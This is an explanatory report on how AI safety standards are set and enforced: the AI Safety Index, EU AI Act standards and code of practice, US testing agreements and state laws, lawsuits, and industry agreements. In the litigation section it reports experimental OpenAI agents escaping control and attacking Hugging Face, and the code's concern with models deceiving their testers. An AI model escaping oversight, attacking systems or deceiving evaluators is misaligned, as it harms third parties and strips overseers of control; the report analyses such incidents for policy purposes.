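| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

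The index raises the same questions about validity as the biology test. The five companies that answered its survey rank as its top five. More responsible companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may have given the reviewers more to credit. The published scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Taking part in the survey is also one of the index's indicators, as is endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. A company can therefore gain credit by agreeing with the index's publisher, regardless of its safety practices.

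The reliability of the grades is unknown, because each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators and the individual grades are confidential. This matters when a score is close to a grade boundary. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the last edition to a C in this one with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If all seven reviewers graded all six areas and each grade counted equally, raising three or four of the 42 grades by one step would have kept OpenAI at a C+.

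No one has shown that companies with better grades cause less harm, which would be the natural test of the grades. Anthropic came first in an edition that closed ten weeks before the company disclosed the gap in its biological weapons filters. The reviewers couldn't have marked Anthropic down for a fault it hadn't yet made public, and a less candid company might never have disclosed it.

The index is more reliable for simple facts than for small differences. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, for example, had published no safety framework, and a reader can confirm that without trusting anyone's choice of scoring weights. The official could use the index to see which companies have published anything to check. To judge the biology model, they would still need its report and someone qualified to test it.

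## How European law makes developers follow standards

A developer can ignore an F on the AI Safety Index, but if it offers its model in the European Union, it must comply with the AI Act, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't. The Act states in general terms what companies must achieve, and most of the detail is in formally voluntary standards and codes. A company that doesn't follow them has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

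### From a legal requirement to a cited standard

EU product law has worked this way since 1985. The European Commission described the method in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. A law states essential requirements, such as that a product must be safe, without technical detail.
2. The Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the European standards organisations, such as CEN and CENELEC.
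3. A committee writes the standard, opens the draft to public comment and puts it to a vote of the national standards bodies.
4. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

The last step is called the presumption of conformity. A finished standard doesn't give a company this legal protection until the Commission cites it. A company may also comply in its own way, but then it has to show that its method is good enough, and a regulator may disagree.

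### High-risk systems: one standard so far

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, a use that the Act classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the company's duties. Under Article 9, the company must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, using much the same cycle as ISO 31000. The obvious risk here is that the software marks down applicants of one sex or ethnic origin. Under Article 17, the company must also have a quality management system, which means written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, record-keeping and incident reports.

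The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers only Article 17, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the standards organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission's citation appeared on 14 October. A company that follows the standard can therefore be presumed to have adequate quality management. No such presumption is available for risk management, because the standard for it is still in development.

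Providers of some biometric systems may assess the systems themselves if they apply harmonised standards to all the requirements. Otherwise, an outside body must do the assessment.

JTC 21, the joint committee set up by CEN and CENELEC in June 2021, is writing the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group on risk and quality management. Consumer, environmental and trade union organisations also take part. Seven Commission officials attend as observers but do not vote or draft.

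### Why the standards are late

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, so the committee began work on requirements that could still change. The Commission amended the request in June 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the committee missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one of August 2025.

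In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, because the Commission judged it unsuitable for Article 17. Its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. A company can use ISO's approach to protect its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people. ETUC (2025), the European trade union confederation, reported that CEN-CENELEC's technical board adopted two decisions in autumn 2025 to support the committee. The first citation still came 41 months after the original request.

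By then the EU had changed the law's timetable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Rules | Original start | Start since the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
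| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Because of the delay, if the company puts its ranking software on the market in November 2027, it can generally keep selling it after those dates without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design.

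Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained time. That is largely fair of the high-risk timetable, since in December 2026 companies still have only one cited standard to work with. If the other standards are as late as the first, there will be the same pressure to postpone the new dates as there was for the old ones.

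### A code in place of standards for general-purpose models

If the biology model from earlier sections were a general-purpose model, its developer would have different duties. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

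By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for these duties, so developers use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, and according to their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, it took nine months. The code's Safety and Security chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It has ten commitments, under which a developer must:

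- write a safety and security framework and keep it up to date
- identify systemic risks, always including four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation
- analyse each risk using model tests, risk modelling, monitoring after release and other information
- set criteria for an acceptable risk, and proceed only if the model meets them
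- apply safeguards against misuse and theft
- send the AI Office a report on each model
- assign responsibility for risks within the company, report serious incidents and keep records

The chapter therefore fills several gaps that Ziosi and colleagues found in developers' own frameworks, such as the lack of a step for estimating risk from test results. But it doesn't specify how large a risk is acceptable. A developer that called the biology model's risk "low" would have to define the word and justify the definition, but could choose the threshold itself.

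### What counts as a rigorous evaluation

Appendix 3 of the chapter calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and the chapter explains what each means and what might demonstrate it. RAND had suggested the same three aims ten weeks earlier.

| Quality | Meaning in the code | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate in the setting tested and free of faults in the method | Large enough samples, test items kept out of training, repeated runs, inspection of transcripts |
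| External validity | The result can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | A record of how the test differs from real conditions, varied test settings |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | A successful repeat by a third party, or data and code supplied to the AI Office |

The biology test could do well on internal validity and reproducibility even if it measured only whether a model recognizes textbook answers. Construct validity is not one of the three named qualities, so an assessor would have to raise this problem under external validity, by asking how answering exam questions differs from dealing with a failed experiment.

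The appendix also covers elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, developers must use methods that are at least state of the art, guard against the model deceiving its testers, and match both the skills of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Testing the biology model with one plain prompt per question would not be enough if a likely attacker could fine-tune it or give it tools.

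Independent outside evaluators must normally assess the model too. Another indicator from the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the access they should have, including the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. This is far more access than METR had for its October review of Anthropic's report. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could become a common excuse because few people can do the work.

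### Turning the code into a company procedure

A developer still has to turn these commitments into instructions for its staff. METR (2025) published a template for a safety and security framework, with a key showing which wording comes from the code or the Act. The August version (METR, 2025) already contained the main parts, and the November version has sections on resources, risk culture, incident response, record-keeping and updates. In the table below, the middle column follows the template and the last column gives invented entries for the biology model.

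| Question for the company | What the template provides | What the company might write |
|---|---|---|
| When do we test? | Trigger points for lighter and full evaluations | A 50-question check each month during training, and a full evaluation before staff use the model |
| When is the model more dangerous? | Risk tiers based on capability | Tier 2 begins when the model doubles beginners' success at a laboratory task |
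| How do we allow for error? | A safety margin | Treat the model as Tier 2 once the increase reaches 50% |
| What happens then? | Safeguards required at each tier | Filters on biology requests and tighter control of the model's weights |
| When might we get there? | An estimate of when the model will reach higher tiers | Between March and September next year |

The template turns a broad duty into questions that an employee can answer and an inspector can check. If the monthly test didn't run in June, the company broke its own procedure, even if people disagree about the risk. But the important numbers are all in the last column. Another company could use the same template, start Tier 2 at a fivefold increase and release a much more dangerous model. The AI Office would then have to argue that a fivefold increase is unacceptable, and the code gives it no figure to cite.

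### Who signed, and what signing changes

Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories to the code. The European Commission's list from September 2026 has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and, according to TechInformed, called the rest "overreach". Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

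Signing the code of practice is weak evidence of how careful a company is. Meta, which did not sign, ranked above two signatories, xAI and Mistral, in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, although the index may miss what companies send privately to the AI Office.

Signing also has limited legal effect. Meta, which hasn't signed, has the same duties under the Act as OpenAI, which has. A signatory can point to the code to show how it complies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a company that hasn't signed must show this by other means. The Commission says signatories benefit from "increased trust". Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act supports the point about fines, because it requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when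 setting them.

Signing the code doesn't bring a presumption of conformity, which only a cited harmonised standard can give. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The code is therefore likely to remain one accepted way of complying, with less legal force than a standard.

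### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models for the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use all of its powers over them:

- It can demand documents and information from a developer.
- If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and demand access through an interface or to the source code.
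- It can require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million. Developers can be fined for refusing access or giving misleading information as well as for breaching their main duties. They have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

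The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems, as opposed to models, when the same company makes both, typically a chatbot running on its developer's own model. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal offices. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which would be €5 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion. However, they can enter premises only inside the EU, and American developers do much of their research elsewhere.

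Early activity under the new powers included planning at EU level. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, had enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents on its agenda on 17 September. Brinsa compares the agenda to the operating plan of a regulator with a caseload. The agenda doesn't show that a case has been opened, but the first steps against a developer would be hard to see from outside because information requests and private dialogues need not become public.

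### Private committees and public law

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how JTC 21 works. It argued that large companies dominate the committee and that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so their development should meet the same principles of openness as other law-making. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, in *James Elliott Construction*, a case about building materials.

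The Commission replied that it monitors the drafting and decides whether to cite the result, and that the European Parliament and member states can object to a cited standard. These controls work best against a standard that plainly contradicts the law. The Commission accepts that it may not interfere with technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements, but that content could determine much of what the Act requires in practice. For example, the Act requires the job-ranking company to reduce discrimination, and a standard might specify which statistical test counts as evidence of discrimination.

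The Commission addressed industry dominance by citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is limited evidence, because "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and counting experts doesn't show who writes the text. Outsiders can't check the figure, since the Commission holds no official statistics and the membership list omits professional affiliations. Money also affects who can take part, because drafting takes years of meetings. EU grants for all standards work, not just AI, average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation and €366,000 for the trade unions.

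The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude AI companies and their technical knowledge. That is a good reason to let the companies take part, but not to keep their experts' employers secret, since a committee could publish affiliations without excluding anyone.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the courts had not decided whether the public has a right to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November the Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

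### Paying to read the rules

Standards organisations fund their work partly by selling copies of their standards. DIN (2026), the German standards body, charges from €149.80 for a draft of EN 18286. That cost is negligible for a large developer, but it might matter to a researcher or small charity that wants to compare several standards.

In March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024). The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once it has cited them, which should now include EN 18286. It says the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but the right to free access begins only after the text is settled, so people who can't pay are most likely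 to find a mistake when it is hardest to correct.

### Could a standard freeze a weak method?

If a committee had specified a test for general-purpose models in 2023, it might well have picked MMLU, which within two years no longer distinguished between the best models. Developers would still have had a legal reason to run it. The Commission's criteria for harmonised standards add to this danger because they call for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, which favours fixed procedures over an evaluator's judgement.

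The code avoids the problem by naming qualities, such as internal validity, and requiring state-of-the-art methods without listing them. That wording can stay the same while the tests change. But a developer can't be sure in advance that its evaluation is good enough, and the AI Office may have to defend its view of the state of the art in court. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed a standing EU taskforce to keep evaluation standards in step with changing risks. The taskforce would reduce this uncertainty if it could publish updates within months.

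Some parts of an evaluation are still stable enough for a harmonised standard because they don't depend on which model is being tested. These include the formula for a standard error, keeping tuning items separate from scored ones, and checking an automated grader against specialists. A standard could specify these parts and leave the choice of test items to guidance that the AI Office revises with each generation of models.

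## How standards reach developers in the United States

No American agency has the EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Congress has not required developers to test these models before release, and NIST's guidance is voluntary. A company may still have to follow a standard because a contract requires it or because a state law holds the company to its own published policy. In other cases, it may follow a standard because officials or judges could act against it later if it doesn't.

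### Testing agreements with CAISSI

A developer can agree to let the government test its models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with NIST's AI centre, now CAISI, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then, the centre had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Meta was not among the five companies.

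NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes tests both before and after release, and says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The tests concern national security, so CAISI might examine whether a biology model helps people make weapons, but not whether it gives technicians good advice. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

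The developer decides what to do about a bad result. NIST speaks only of "voluntary product improvements". That can be enough when the repair is easy. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. But if CAISI found that the biology model greatly helped beginners, and the only remedy was a three-month delay, the developer would lose customers to its rivals by waiting, and the announced terms would not oblige it to wait.

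The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Officials sometimes go beyond persuasion. The same brief mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, though it doesn't explain the legal basis. This gives developers a reason to take CAISI's suggestions seriously, but they can't tell from any published standard what would lead officials to do it again.

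### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, calls it a scaled-back version of a draft that he rejected hours before he was due to sign it in May. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this procedure:

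1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
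5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline to take part, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. The order also covers only cyber capabilities. Thirty days is probably long enough to run automated tests of those, since GPT-6 Astra typically needed less than two days to get through AISI's hardest simulated network. Thirty days would be too short for a laboratory trial with beginners, which can take eight weeks.

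The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were already discussing the next steps. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not released the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start using it. Outsiders therefore know which agencies are responsible and how long the review can last, but not what makes a model "covered".

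Keeping the test items secret is reasonable because attackers could learn from them and developers could train on them. Those reasons don't apply to the starting date or to the rules for choosing trusted partners, who get a powerful model before their competitors do.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, although government agencies would still make the final decision. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does.

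The second proposal seems easy to accept, because NIST could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the tests. The first would give the assessors independence from AI companies, because the assessors' contracts restrict outside work. It would give them less independence from the government, because the Defense Department sponsors the centres that the memo names and includes the NSA. An assessor could still find a technical error, but might hesitate to say that its sponsor had set the threshold in the wrong place.

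Law firms expect the framework to matter even though it is voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and says the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. The Congressional Research Service says the framework could leave gaps if major developers don't participate, if "covered model" is defined narrowly, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks.

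### Buying only what passes

CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies. NIST says it will support the evaluation of models during procurement for USAi, a GSA platform where federal employees can use AI models from several companies.

A buyer can turn voluntary guidance into an obligation by writing it into a contract. Suppose the General Services Administration required benchmark scores produced by NIST's procedure, with a human check on any automated grader. A developer would have to agree to these terms to get the contract, and would breach it by skipping the check. If the developer knowingly made a false claim to get paid, it could owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, plus penalties. The developer might also use the procedure for its other customers, because running one procedure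 for everyone is often easier than running two.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A supplier can't show that a system is steerable until somebody specifies a test for steerability, and NIST's guidance is one possible source of a suitable method.

Procurement requirements affect only developers that sell to the government, and they apply only to the products agencies buy. They would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, which were running on experimental models inside OpenAI. The threat of losing government revenue is also not always strong. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's access for $1, so they presumably wanted something other than immediate revenue, such as future contracts or the reputation of a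 government supplier.

### State laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, following amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

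| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, with amendments in 2026 |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers with the main duties | Over 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
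| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Neither law requires a developer to adopt a particular NIST or ISO document. The biology model's developer would probably meet the requirement to describe its approach by writing that it had considered NIST's benchmark procedure and preferred its own. If its framework said that it followed NIST's procedure, but it then tuned its prompts on the scored questions, it would have violated its own framework, and the state could seek a penalty.

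This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise as little as possible. Publication weakens that incentive somewhat, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare companies' frameworks. The fines are also small compared with those under the EU AI Act, which can reach 3% of a large company's worldwide turnover.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Legislators can't yet tell which safety rules work, so the law lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. The report says much depends on choices California is still making, such as how detailed the frameworks must be. Illinois has adopted a similar approach.

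People outside government have done most of the visible checking so far. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied. In September the Midas Project made another complaint, about the Astra models. The group claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can check whether a promised assessment has been published much more easily than they can check its quality.

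Congress could override, or pre-empt, these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium. The following month Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and no federal statute appears to have pre-empted SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026.

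### Can ignoring a standard count as negligence?

To win a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. A written standard mostly helps to show what care was reasonable. A developer that ignored widely accepted guidance would have to explain why, but might have a good reason. Following the guidance isn't a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have warned the crews. Few tug owners had installed radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

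Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a court may presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes a negligence per se claim against OpenAI that treats a chatbot's medical advice as unlicensed medical practice. NIST guidance is not a law, so ignoring it can't create that presumption. It is an open question whether violating SB 53 could.

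California's suit against OpenAI shows how a company's own policies can be used against it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance (conduct that endangers the public) rather than negligence. It alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested experimental models under strict control, but failed to follow its internal policies and missed signs that agents had already escaped. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it first learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

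In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026) that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That answer somewhat weakens a claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it does much less to weaken a claim of deception, because other companies' failures don't make OpenAI's assurances true.

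*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Each would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, but other developers' lawyers would read it.

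NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* in the autumn, after the attack, so the document is weak evidence of what OpenAI should have known in July. A developer that had a similar escape in 2027 would find it harder to argue that nobody had described reasonable precautions.

Other cases will test negligence more directly. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's suit against OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT includes a negligence claim, among others. In March a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million, a verdict that Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes as relevant to AI developers. Juries are evidently willing to find a software design negligent, but it is still unclear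 how much weight they would give to a technical standard for AI testing.

### How close should testers be to the White House?

Political leaders changed two of the federal bodies behind this guidance in 2026. NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, which began in 2024 with about 200 members, became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National reports that it will focus on innovation and adoption while continuing some of its earlier work. It has six task groups on measurement and evaluation, and NIST has invited more organisations to join. The consortium can still do sound measurement work without "safety" in its name, but its members may spend less time on tests that are likely to discourage adoption of a model.

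Who directs CAISSI is also changing. Reuters, citing The Information, said the three officials due to move to the White House would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had already invited both men to help manage the centre.

One practical argument for the move is that a White House official can settle a dispute between departments faster than a laboratory director can, and such a dispute could use up much of a 30-day review. Developers may also take a warning from the president's staff more seriously.

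But the White House also wants American companies to win, so it would not welcome a bad result for a leading American model. CAISSI evaluates Chinese models too, and foreign governments will be less likely to trust those comparisons if political staff control them. Politics can also easily interrupt testing. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, and reversed that decision in October. The request had threatened one of the few outside checks on those models.

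The need for coordination justifies having someone from CAISSI at the White House, but not putting the people who score the tests under political direction. CAISSI could protect them by setting its methods and publication dates before it sees the results, much as the government announces the release dates of its employment figures in advance. Classified findings would need a different arrangement, such as a confidential report to Congress.

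### If a developer ignores the standard

| Route | What follows |
|---|---|
| Testing agreement | CAISSI can tell the developer and other agencies what it found, but the developer can release the model anyway |
| White House framework | No penalty; the developer forgoes the government's early review |
| Procurement | The developer may lose the sale, or owe damages if it had promised to follow the standard |
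| State law | No penalty for choosing a different method and saying so; a fine for failing to publish a framework or to follow it |
| Courts | Usually nothing until someone is harmed or misled; then the standard can be evidence in a case that may end in damages, penalties or a court order |

Of these routes, only procurement can readily make a company follow a NIST document exactly, and only for what the government buys. State law and the courts can apply beyond government purchases, but they most affect companies that have made specific promises. A developer that publishes a detailed framework and sometimes falls short of it may face more legal trouble than one that promised very little.

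## Agreements among developers and between countries

A developer that tests more strictly than its rivals bears the whole cost of the delay but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose two companies share sales worth 100 units. Each can release a new model immediately or first spend three months on strict tests that cost 5 units. If only one company tests, the other takes 20 units of sales from it. Every untested release costs each company 15 units on average, because an accident would hurt the whole industry.

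| | B tests | B doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A earns 45, B earns 45 | A earns 10, B earns 55 |
| A doesn't test | A earns 55, B earns 10 | A earns 20, B earns 20 |

Each company earns 10 units more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. But if both skip them, each earns 20 units instead of the 45 it would earn if both tested. A common standard solves this problem if breaking it costs a company more than the 10 units it would gain. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 40 units. Companies may not need an agreement when the tests are quick. If a company that skipped them would take less than 10 units of its rival's sales, each company would do better to test, whatever the other did.

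Strict measurement can also make a careful company look worse. If one developer works hard to elicit its model's knowledge of biology and reports a score of 80%, while a rival with an equally capable model tries one plain prompt and reports 65%, the careful developer's model will seem more dangerous. A shared procedure would remove that disadvantage even without a penalty.

People inside the companies describe the same pressure. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that staff, including senior executives, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

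### What the Frontier Model Forum asks of its members

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways in which its members check a model for dangerous capabilities:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model with one that the developer has already judged safe.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts think most attackers lack, such as laboratory technique.
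- A threat simulation has people work through a large part of an attack in harmless form, with and without the model.

Comparing a new model with one already released is usually enough if the new model is well behind the leaders. If not, the developer looks for a bottleneck that the model can't remove, and if there is none, it runs a simulation. The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices was close to a simulation, while the 300-question biology test belongs at the comparison stage. If the developer had already released a model that scored 85% on the test without safeguards, a score of 80% would be some evidence that the new model is acceptable too. But if the developer was wrong to judge the older model acceptable, it would repeat the mistake with the new one.

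The document doesn't commit members to any of this. The Frontier Model Forum calls it a snapshot of current practice and accepts any other method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety. The document sets no pass mark or minimum sample size, and it doesn't cover safeguard testing, monitoring after release or external assessment. An outside reviewer can still use it to ask why a developer stopped at the first stage.

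At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, that they would publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. One of the 16 was Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Two years later, the AI Safety Index found that Z.ai had published no safety framework. The commitments include no penalty for breaking them beyond the damage to a company's reputation.

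### A shared safety grade

MLCommons offers companies a common test, AILuminate, rather than a set of shared commitments. The first full version of the benchmark, released in December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts across 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate and advice on self-harm. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half private. A group of AI models grades the answers.

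A chatbot's grade depends mostly on how its rate of unsafe answers compares with that of a reference built from two small, openly available models. It earns "Good" if its rate is between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and "Very Good" if its rate is below half the reference rate. "Excellent" requires unsafe answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, or at most 11 out of 12,000.

AILuminate gives a buyer results for different companies' products on the same hidden questions with the same grader, which the Forum's document doesn't. But it measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers, not how much harm its model could do. A highly capable model that reliably refuses unsafe requests could earn the top grade, and that grade wouldn't show what a thief who removed the model's safeguards would gain, so the biosecurity official would still need a capability test.

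### The Altman–Brockman proposal

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed a stronger kind of agreement in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

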